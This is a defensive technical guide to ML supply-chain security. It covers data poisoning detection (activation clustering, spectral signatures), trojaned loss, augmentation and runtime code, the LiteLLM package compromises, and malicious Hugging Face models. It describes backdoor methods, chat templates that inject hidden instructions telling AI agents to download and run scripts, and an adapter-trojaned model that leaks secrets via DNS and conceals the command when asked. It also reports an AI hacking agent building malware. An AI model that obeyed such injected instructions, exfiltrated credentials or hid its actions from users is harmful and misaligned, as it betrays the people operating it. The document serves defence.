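Hashing a dataset or keeping a private copy doesn't help if the data was poisoned from the start. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release someone could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues suggested protecting Wikipedia snapshots by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators undo bad edits. They estimated that increasing the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. A subtle edit that no moderator recognises as malicious would still get through.

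### Deduplication and limits on sources

Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents, so it should catch an attacker who posts the same page hundreds of times. It had no effect on the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' test, where each comment was a small part of a different page. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their poison, so few of their documents would be near-copies.

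A developer can also limit how much data comes from any one source. If no account may contribute more than 100 examples, an attacker who needs 250 must control at least three accounts. This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. For web pages, Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before the text enters the corpus, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

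If the company crowdsources its labels, it can ask three workers about each image and take the majority answer. If 2% of workers are malicious and all choose the same wrong label, about 1,000 of 50,000 labels would be wrong with one worker per image. With three workers assigned at random, about 60 would be wrong, because at least two of the three would have to be malicious. Voting does not catch clean-label poison, because honest workers would give those images the same labels.

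### Activation clustering

The remaining checks use a model trained on the suspect data. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign get the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
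2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the examples by label and compress each example's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Divide each group into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters even from clean data. The clusters' relative size is one clue. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. A more reliable test is to train another model without the suspicious cluster and see how it classifies the excluded examples. If it classifies most of the excluded "speed limit" examples as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

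A person can also inspect the clusters. In a set of film reviews, the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse", added to positive reviews that were labelled negative. The method separated 479 reviews from 4,798 others, and the most characteristic words of the smaller cluster included the signature, "good" and "fun".

Accuracy was close to 100% on digits, road signs and reviews, but 10% to 33% of the examples in each targeted class were poisoned. Splitting the examples into two clusters is much less informative when only a handful are poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering does not separate poisoned examples well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

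### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of dividing the class in two. They take the activations of one late layer as the example's representation, written *R*(*x*), and compare it with the others that have the same label. The score of example *i* is:

$$
\tau_i = \left( \left( R(x_i) - \hat{R} \right) \cdot v \right)^2
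$$

Here *R̂* is the average representation for that label, and subtracting it centres the data. The top singular vector, *v*, has length 1 and points in the direction in which the centred representations vary most. The score is an example's squared distance from the average along *v*. If the trigger strongly affects the representation, it may determine the direction of *v*, and the poisoned examples will then have high scores.

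Suppose that six images have the label "bird" and the network represents each with only two numbers. The average is (3, 5).

| Image | Representation | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 5) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| B | (2, 8) | (−1, 3) | 1 |
| C | (2, 2) | (−1, −3) | 1 |
| D | (2, 5) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| E | (3, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| F (poisoned) | (8, 5) | (5, 0) | 25 |

The squares of the first centred numbers add up to 32 and those of the second to 18, and the two numbers don't vary together. The top singular vector is therefore (1, 0), and each score is the square of the first centred number. Image F stands out clearly. B and C are further from the average than A, but they have lower scores because they differ from it mostly in the second number.

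The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned examples a class might contain. Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times that many examples, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrain. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 per class, they added 500 planes with a trigger and the label "bird". A model trained on this data classified 89.8% of triggered planes as birds. Removal left seven poisoned images, and the retrained model made this error 1.5% of the time, close to the 1.2% of a clean model. With only 250 poisoned images, 57 remained, but the error rate still fell to 2.0%.

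Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method can separate nearly all the poison from the clean data:

$$
\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}
$$

The left side is the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations. On the right, *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share of the class. If *σ*² is 1, the guarantee requires the averages to be about 7.7 apart at 10% poison and about 77 apart at 0.1%, so a low poisoning rate helps an attacker hide. The method may still work with a smaller gap, but the guarantee no longer applies.

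### Poison designed to blend in

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean examples have visibly different representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed poisoned data to violate this assumption. They kept the correct labels on some images that contained the trigger, so the model could not rely on the trigger alone. They also used weakened versions of the trigger in training and the full version in the attack. The attacker did not need to control the training process.

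They tested these adaptive attacks and several older ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images per attack. The adaptive attacks also used correctly labelled images as cover. SPECTRE, in the last column, is a later method related to spectral signatures that uses stronger statistics. The figures show the share of poisoned images each method removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
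|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, wrong label | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Faint image over the whole picture, wrong label | 0.0% | 53.8% | 96.4% |
| Clean label | 33.3% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Adaptive, faint image | 0.0% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive, patches | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

Human reviewers missed the clean-label examples but the two spectral methods caught them, so it makes sense to use both kinds of check. The adaptive attacks defeated all three methods. After cleaning with SPECTRE and retraining, the adaptive patch attack still succeeded 94.8% of the time. Disguise weakened the adaptive faint-image attack more. Without any defence, it succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version. Qi and colleagues also found that their attacks became much easier to detect with around 1,000 poisoned images. Limiting an attacker to a few examples may therefore make those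 examples harder to find.

### Large corpora and unseen data

These experiments used tens of thousands of images with ten labels. Running text has no short list of labels to group examples by. Both clustering and spectral signatures also require the developer to train a model on the suspect data and then retrain it on what remains after filtering, which is practical for a small classifier but barely practical for a large LLM.

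Manual review doesn't scale either. At 1,000 tokens per document, the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus would make 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. An automatic filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 260,000 clean documents. If it caught 90% of the poisoned documents, an attacker could plant 2,500 and 250 would remain in the corpus.

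A fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples is better suited to thorough checking. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies the spectral method on models that process program code. Every attack tested in the paper reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

A buyer who receives only the weights can't run any of these checks. The buyer can ask for the list of sources, the hashes and the screening results, which are useful if the supplier is honest but careless. A dishonest supplier could hand over a clean dataset that it never used. It also doesn't need to keep the poisoning rate low, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* points out that such a supplier could poison the entire training set. The buyer then has to examine the model itself. For LLMs, some scanners try to recover the poisoned text from the weights.

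## Checking the code and libraries that run the training

A company can screen every example in its dataset and still train a trojaned model, because an attacker may have altered the code that processes the examples. The altered code can create poisoned examples in memory during training and discard them a moment later. The stored dataset stays clean, so checking its hashes or reviewing its examples won't reveal the attack. Much of the code comes from outside the company, and an attacker could alter it at several points.

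### The loss computation

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted trojans by altering the code that computes the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the training data or the finished model.

The malicious code first computes the usual loss. It then copies some of the inputs, adds the trigger, changes the labels and computes a second loss on the copies. The result it returns is a weighted sum:

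$$
\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{trojan}}
$$

The rest of the training program is unaltered. It lowers this number as it would lower any loss, and the model learns both tasks.

If *α*₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the trojan, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy falls. An attacker who can't see the model can't tune *α*₀ and *α*₁, so the code calculates them during training. It chooses the mixture of the two gradients that gives the shortest combined gradient. For example, if the two gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 3, the code sets *α*₀ to 0.9 and *α*₁ to 0.1, and a small step lowers both losses at the same rate.

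On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the trojaned model labelled 99% of images with a nine-pixel trigger pattern as "hen". Accuracy was 65.3% with or without the trojan. Another model classified film reviews as positive or negative. After the attack, it labelled 98% of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive, whatever they said about the film.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular PyTorch libraries checked only the shape of the loss (its dimensions), not its value. A developer could run the loss code on a fixed batch and compare the result with a known answer. But when the researchers trained the ImageNet model from scratch, the attack code stayed inactive until the loss fell below 2. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9, so a test on an untrained model would give the correct value and miss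 the attack. The developer would have to repeat the test with a trained model.

A stronger proposed check uses the computational graph, a record of the operations that produced the loss. The attacker's second loss requires another pass through the model, which adds operations to the graph. An expert inspects and signs the correct graph once, and the training program compares it with the actual graph at every step. The check assumes that the attacker has changed only the loss code.

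### Data augmentation

Augmentation code makes random changes to training images, such as cropping or mirroring them, so that the model learns to cope with variation. *Flareon* (2022) describes an attack that adds a few lines to this code to shift the pixels of some images slightly, in a pattern that depends on the image's class. The labels and the loss function stay the same, but the model learns to associate each pattern with its class. The attacker can later apply one class's pattern to an image of another class to make the model misclassify it.

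Turner and colleagues had little success when they added a trigger to correctly labelled images but did not make the images harder to recognise. An attacker who tampers with augmentation code can alter images in every batch, whereas one who poisons a dataset has to keep the number of planted examples low.

A check of the computational graph would miss this attack because the code alters the images before they reach the model. The developer can instead save some augmented images, run a trusted copy of the code on the same original images with the same random seed, and compare the results. If the two copies should behave identically, any difference needs an explanation.

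### The runtime

The runtime that executes the training code may contain a trojan even if the code itself is clean. The trojan in *(A)iSpy*, from July 2026, acts between the backward pass and the optimizer step, when the gradients are complete but the weights have not changed. In Raschka's example, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 became 0.48. If an extension multiplied that gradient by five, the weight would become 0.40 instead, with no change to the training script.

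An extension has the most access in ONNX Runtime because ONNX Runtime lays out the training step in advance as a graph. The gradients are named outputs of that graph, so they are easy to find. PyTorch computes gradients as it goes, so outside code needs functions called hooks to reach them. TensorRT runs models that are already trained, so it has no gradients to change.

The backdoor attack requires the victim to install the malicious package and an attacker outside the company to coordinate with it. The attacker marks at least one poisoned image with a faint noise pattern that the extension can recognise, and gets the image into the training data. The pattern covers the whole image, so cropping removes only part of it. When the extension finds a marked image, it subtracts the pattern so that the model learns the attacker's trigger instead of the noise. It then inserts the image into later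 batches (200 by default) and multiplies the gradients for those batches by five, which is low enough to keep them within their normal range.

The paper's introduction gives an attack success rate (ASR) of over 97% with a single poisoned image on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but in the detailed results only CIFAR-10 reaches that figure. The table shows the average ASR over three runs for two triggers, a white square and a slight warping of the image.

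| Dataset | Square, ordinary runtime | Square, malicious runtime | Warp, ordinary runtime | Warp, malicious runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

Five malware scanners (ClamAV, LOKI, CAPA, Malcat and YARA) did not identify the extension as malicious. None of the public rule sets the researchers surveyed describes runtime trojans, so the scanners had no rule that would match it. SPECTRE and a newer data filter, TED, detected at least 90% of the poisoned images in the two CIFAR datasets when the poisoning rate was 2.5%, but missed the poisoned image when there was only one. A monitor that used summaries of timing and activations had an ROC-AUC of 0.492, which is no better than guessing.

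The evidence about scanners for finished models is weaker. Models with the warp trigger passed two of them, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, but other researchers had designed that trigger to evade such tools. *(A)iSpy* does not claim that the white square would pass. BAIT, an LLM scanner, also raised no alarm, but the researchers ran it on models from a different attack, in which the extension hid the victim's training settings in the model. One version of that attack changed each affected weight by at most half a millionth.

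### Random numbers

Some attacks control a model's output without changing its weights. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. With the usual settings fixed, the same noise and prompt give the same image. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious package replaces the function that supplies the noise with one that returns noise the attacker has chosen. The malicious code is in the package, not the weights, and it runs when the model generates images, not during training. Neither a hash of the model file nor a scan of the weights would therefore reveal it.

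You et al. used a similarity score, on which 1 means identical, to measure how closely the results matched the attacker's image. When the user typed the prompt the attacker expected, the score was 1.00 in all 100 trials. With other prompts it was between 0.22 and 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for ordinary random noise. The attacker therefore has full control over the result only if they can guess the user's prompt.

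As a defence, You and colleagues passed noise from a quantum hardware device directly to the image generator. This bypassed the compromised function, and the similarity fell to ordinary levels. Noise from any trusted noise source should work too. The simplest version of the attack supplies the same noise every time, so a tester would detect it by requesting noise twice and comparing the results, although the researchers call the attack inherently undetectable.

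### Attacks on real projects

Attackers have already put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used package that lets programs call LLMs from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, warned a security mailing list about versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. (*(A)iSpy* wrongly dates the incident to 2024.) PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the attack followed the exposure of an access token through Trivy, a security scanner. The malicious versions stole passwords and other credentials when someone installed them. Datadog Security Labs notes that these were releases of the real package, so checking for a misspelled name would not have helped. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported that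 the attack may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations.

A second attack followed on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's own account. In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a master key. Staff removed the file containing it but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to obtain an access token for the account that owned LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and then stole the tokens of two engineers. The attacker redirected the release system to a malicious repository, started a release with one token and approved it with another. Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC, and PyPI stopped distributing it at 13:23.

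Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, trace the theft to Python startup hooks, code that Python runs whenever it starts and that can therefore run even if a program never uses LiteLLM. The malware could also load more code from a remote server. These accounts describe only credential theft, but an attacker who can run code on a training machine could also tamper with models.

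An insider can interfere with training without compromising a package. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said that its commercial models were unaffected and that reports of losses above $10 million were seriously exaggerated. This was sabotage, not a known case of a trojan. Sabotage that damages a model's performance gives developers a reason to investigate, but a trojaned model performs normally.

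### Pinned versions, review and isolated builds

A developer pins a package by recording its exact version and hash, and the installer then rejects any other file. Pinning would have kept out the October release. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, anyone who installed LiteLLM without a fixed version between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC was at risk. So was anyone who ran a ready-made software image under a name such as "latest", which a publisher can reassign to new contents.

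Pinning proves that a file is the one the team approved, but the team may have approved a malicious file. If the team waits a week before approving a new version, other users may discover obvious malware first, as they would have in October. But waiting delays security fixes and gives little protection against a trojan that nobody notices.

Reviewers can compare each new version with the last approved one and look for changes to labels, losses, gradients or runtime extensions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered manual review the only defence then available against malicious changes to open-source machine-learning frameworks. Review can show that the source code contains no obvious attack, but many packages also include compiled files that reviewers can't easily read.

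The team can address this problem with an isolated build, compiling the reviewed source on a clean machine with no internet access and using only the result. This shows that the package came from the reviewed source, but the package will still contain any malicious code the reviewers missed. Build machines should also hold as few passwords and tokens as possible. The LiteLLM attacker ran jobs on the company's automated build system to extract the ones stored there.

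Cutting off a training machine's internet access would also stop malware from sending out stolen credentials, but it would not stop the *(A)iSpy* extension, which hides stolen settings in the model itself.

### Signatures and approvals

A signature on a package shows that someone with access to the signing key or the release system published it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the package is safe. LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0, so its signature was genuine. Developers can also sign a malicious package deliberately, or because they don't know that one of its components is compromised. Signatures on model files have the same limitation.

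Separation of duties means that no one person can both make a change and approve it, which makes sabotage harder for a single dishonest employee. LiteLLM normally required releases to be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. Earlier that week, it had begun to let any two engineers start and approve a release, to speed up the process. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, so the system recorded two approvals even though both came from the attacker.

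Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway, though this would have left more evidence in the logs. To be sure that two people agree, a company needs a form of approval that an attacker can't give with a stolen token, and no single account should be able to switch off the requirement.

### Rerunning part of the training

A developer can also check the result of training by repeating part of it on an independent set of software. During the original run, the developer regularly saves the weights, the optimizer's internal state, the order of the examples and the random seeds. A second machine, with a different runtime and no shared extensions, loads one of these checkpoints, repeats the next few steps and compares its weights with the recorded ones. *(A)iSpy* proposes rerunning selected steps like this but does not test the method.

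If the weights match, the recorded data and code account for how the weights changed in that part of the run. The check can only detect tampering in software that differs between the two machines. If both use the same malicious loss function, both will plant the trojan and their weights will match. An independent runtime can expose a malicious extension, but to check the loss or augmentation code, the developer needs a separately written version of it.

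The developer should choose the steps to check at random after the run, so that the attacker can't avoid them. If an attack changes 10% of the steps, checking 20 gives an 88% chance of including at least one changed step. If it changes only 200 steps out of 100,000, the chance is 4%, and the developer would have to check about 1,500 steps to raise it to 95%. The developer should also always check the last steps, because the *(A)iSpy* extension writes stolen settings into the weights at the end of training.

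Two training runs may not match exactly even if nobody has tampered with either. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software and sometimes the run. Möller and colleagues used these rounding differences as triggers. In training, each step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences can grow.

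Rerunning training on the same hardware and software in a deterministic mode can make the weights match exactly, but it would also reload the suspect extension and repeat the tampering. With independent software, the developer has to allow some difference in the weights. The developer can set a limit by running the same short segment of training several times on trusted systems and measuring how much the weights vary. Restarting each comparison from a recorded checkpoint keeps the differences from building up.

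Suppose reruns of one step without tampering differ by at most 0.00002 in any weight. A gradient multiplied by five, as in the earlier example, would leave the weight at 0.40 instead of 0.48, an obvious difference of 0.08. A change of 0.0000005 would be 40 times smaller than the allowed difference, so the comparison would not detect it.

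## Admitting a downloaded model file

A company that downloads a finished model can rarely rerun its training, but it can inspect every file that came with it. These files often include programs and text as well as weights. In autumn 2026, researchers reported three campaigns on the model hub Hugging Face in which attackers used the programs or text, without needing to train a trojan into the weights.

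### What a download contains

A repository on a model hub is a folder of files. The largest hold the weights. A configuration file gives the number and sizes of the layers, and a tokenizer file gives the rules for splitting text into tokens. Chat models also have a chat template, a short program that formats a conversation as the single text the model reads. If the architecture is new, the repository may include Python code for it. Some formats, such as ONNX, store the computation graph (the full list of operations) with the weights. Some repositories contain only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a separate base model.

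| Part | While loading | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a pickle file | Can run code | Can contain a trojan |
| Weights in a tensor-only file | Cannot run code unless the loader has a bug | Can contain a trojan |
| Configuration | Can point the loader to code in the repository | Can change settings that affect outputs |
| Python code | Runs if the user permits it | Can alter any input or output |
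| Tokenizer | Data only, unless it comes with its own code | Can change the tokens the model receives |
| Chat template | Usually inactive | Can add hidden instructions |
| Computation graph | Usually data only | Can contain a branch that responds to a trigger |
| Adapter | Depends on its file format | Can contain a trojan |

Code that runs when a model file is loaded can harm the computer even if nobody gives the model an input. The attacks in the last column have no effect until someone uses the model, so a successful test load is little evidence that they are absent.

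### Code that runs on loading

Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects, and many older PyTorch models use it. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of these instructions call functions. Normally these functions create tensors, but an attacker can name a function that starts a program when the file is loaded. Rapid7 found attackers using PyTorch files on Hugging Face this way to install malware that gives them remote control of a machine. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked calls to arbitrary functions when loading weights, which prevents the usual form of the attack.

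Python code in the repository is a more direct route. The configuration file can name Python files, and Hugging Face's Transformers library runs them if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The code runs before the library reads any weights, so the repository doesn't need to contain a model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) calls `trust_remote_code` and a similar option, `trust_repo`, a critical security concern.

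Leaving `trust_remote_code` off has not always been enough. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Hugging Face Transformers that let a model's configuration file run an attacker's code during an ordinary load. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports that this happened even with the option set to false. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x.

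### Hidden instructions in the chat template

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "What is a mortgage?" A normal template might put the developer's instructions first and then the question, with markers to show where each begins. A poisoned template also inserts the attacker's text, which never appears in the chat window. It can insert this text every time or only when the question contains a certain phrase.

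*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes three models whose templates added text in response to the words "What is". The text was an instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

To a user, a conditional template looks just like a trojan with a trigger. The weights are clean, though, so scanning them would find nothing, and replacing the template removes the problem.

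Templates are programs, but most runtimes execute them in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system, which some attackers try to escape. Transformers has a protected engine that blocks the known escapes. A server that runs templates without this protection may execute the attacker's code.

The method was known before anyone found it in real attacks. Düzgün notes that Pillar Security demonstrated it in July 2025 and that Fogel and colleagues measured it in 2026 on 18 models and four inference engines.

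### Bytes after the last tensor

GGUF is a popular format for running LLMs on personal computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. One file holds the weights, the tokenizer and the template. A table near the start gives the position and size of each tensor, and the runtime reads only those parts of the file. If the last tensor ends at byte 4,500,000,000 of a 4,511,500,000-byte file, the runtime ignores the final 11.5 megabytes. An attacker can store a program there, and the model will load and answer as usual.

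The hidden program runs only if someone or something extracts and starts it, such as a user who copies a command from the model's reply. A checker can find the extra bytes by comparing where the last tensor ends with the length of the file.

Safetensors, a format that stores only tensors and a short description of them, doesn't have this gap, because its loader rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly. An attacker can still hide malware in the weights. Düzgün cites *EvilModel* (2021), which stored malware in their least significant bits, where changes hardly affect the model. The malware would also need something outside the file to extract it.

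### A trigger built into the graph

An architectural trojan is an extra branch in the computation graph. If *f*(*x*) is the honest model's output for input *x*, the altered graph could compute:

$$
y = (1 - d(x))\, f(x) + d(x)\, t
$$

Here *d*(*x*) is a small detector that outputs 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and *t* is the attacker's chosen output, which could be "no person" in the warehouse detector. *y* equals *t* when the trigger is present and *f*(*x*) otherwise, so the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger doesn't change.

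In Gu and colleagues' *BadNets* experiments, the buyer specified the architecture, so the supplier couldn't add a second network. A buyer who downloads a complete graph doesn't have that protection. Retraining might not help, because it changes the weights in *f*, but a trigger detector built from fixed operations, such as comparing a few pixels with a constant, has no weights to change.

The buyer can avoid the supplier's graph by loading only the weights into a trusted implementation of the same architecture. If that isn't possible, an engineer can list the operations in the graph and compare them with the published design. The engineer should investigate any path from the input to the output that bypasses most of the layers, and any comparison with an unexplained constant. This check can find a branch added to the graph but not a trojan in the weights.

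### Trojans in weights and adapters

Adapters make trojaned weights cheap to produce and share. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$
W' = W + BA
$$

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. That is enough to give a model a new writing style or a trojan. A team that has thoroughly tested a base model still has to test it with each adapter, because the combination is a different model.

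In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) built an adapter of this kind for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Training took about three hours on one Apple computer. The trigger was access to a command-line tool in the first turn of a conversation, so it didn't depend on anything the user typed. When the tool was available, the model ran one command that read a secret (a fake one in this experiment) from its environment and leaked it through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It then answered the user's question normally.

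The adapter was a safetensors file with nothing executable in it, so a file scanner would have been right to find no malicious code. The format prevents code from running when the file is loaded, but the harmful command came from the model's output, and the agent software ran it like any other command.

Ordinary testing would also have missed the trojan. The model behaved like any other chatbot when it had no command-line tool. When it had one, it completed all six tasks in a short coding test, one more than the base model. The researchers tried five tool-calling formats in each of nine environments, and the model behaved as trained in all 45 combinations, which included doing nothing when it had no tool. System prompts that explicitly forbade such commands did not stop it in any of 20 trials. When the researchers asked the model afterwards what it had run, it did not disclose the command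 in any of ten trials.

These results come from one base model at one size, and the tests used only six opening messages. The researchers also found that their own checks had passed a version of the adapter that worked only with certain wordings of the system prompt, because all their test prompts used similar wording. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could easily make the same mistake.

### Three campaigns in autumn 2026

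The attackers found on Hugging Face that autumn used simpler methods. From September, someone published fake versions of Qwen2, a family of open LLMs, that relied on `trust_remote_code`. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises Pluto Security's investigation, which found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model, only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. After Hugging Face removed the first group, another 19 repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

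On 24 November, a new account published a fake Llama model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an investigation by the security company JFrog, which concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, had built and uploaded the model. The repository combined three attack routes: Python code, pickle files and a chat template designed to escape its engine. The malware stole credentials and uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the model was uploaded, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account released a second malicious repository, which contained no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

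Two days later, Düzgün's Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Three were the "What is" models. The other two, from the account Mir2k, had malware after the last tensor. The account uploaded them with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command. Running the command would extract and start the malware.

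The title of Düzgün's report mentions more than 2,400 victims, but according to the text, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person can download a file many times, and loading a Mir2k model did not by itself start the malware, so nobody knows how many computers it infected. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. This rate covers only poisoned templates and hidden bytes, not trojans in the weights.

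A team would have avoided all three campaigns if it had accepted only safetensors files, run none of the repository's code and supplied its own chat template.

### Verify the publisher

Checks on a model file should start before the download. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) describes a malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The repository reproduced the original description almost word for word and added a program that installed malware. It was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads, so popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine.

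It is safer to find a model through the link on its developer's official website. If the file comes from a third party, the team should check who runs the account, how long it has existed and how it produced the file. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the Mir2k account was new and had 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to appear soon.

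Checking the publisher catches impostors. It doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a genuine account, or if an honest publisher has built on a trojaned model without knowing it.

### Pin the exact revision

Hubs let publishers change a repository after release, so the team should pin a model as it would a package, by its commit (the identifier of one exact version) and file hashes. Everyone in the company should then use that copy. A team that pinned a Mir2k model on 24 November would have kept the clean template when the account replaced it two days later, but its copy would still have contained the malware stored after the last tensor.

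Hashes also help to find copies elsewhere. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five models, but KIberblick found one of the "What is" files, with an identical hash, still available from Ollama's library under another name.

eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company found no evidence of altered public models after AI agents broke into its production systems in July 2026, but the intrusion means that a buyer should, where possible, get the expected hash from the developer and not only from the hub.

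### Prefer files that hold only tensors

If a model is available in both pickle and safetensors, the team should use safetensors. This prevents attacks through pickle and leaves no room for extra bytes at the end of the file. It doesn't protect against malicious Python code, configuration files or templates elsewhere in the repository. If only a pickle file exists, the team can convert it on an isolated machine and keep only the converted file.

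File size is a useful check. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed language model of 10.2 kilobytes. At two bytes per weight, a file that size could hold about 5,000 weights, whereas even a small LLM has hundreds of millions.

### Read the template and the code

An engineer can read most chat templates in a few minutes. The template should loop over the messages and add markers. Some legitimate templates also contain a default instruction or a description of available tools, so an English sentence in one doesn't prove an attack. The best test is to compare the downloaded template with the original developer's and explain every difference. A condition that depends on the user's words, or an instruction to run a command, would be very hard to justify.

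The team can also avoid the question by using its own template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) recommends giving the runtime a reviewed template file instead of the embedded one. For models in other formats, the template is usually in a separate file, which the team can replace.

Python code takes longer to review. A reviewer should ask why the model needs it, since Transformers already includes implementations of most common architectures. There is no obvious reason for a model definition to open network connections, start programs or read environment variables. Review works well against crude malware like the fake Qwen2 script, but skilled attackers can disguise what their code does.

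### Scan the files

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several hubs and found that only Hugging Face had active, documented security measures. It scans uploads for malware, dangerous pickle instructions and exposed passwords, uses outside scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and labels a model "Safe" if the scans find nothing. PyTorch Hub had no hub-level protection and ran whatever Python code a repository contained.

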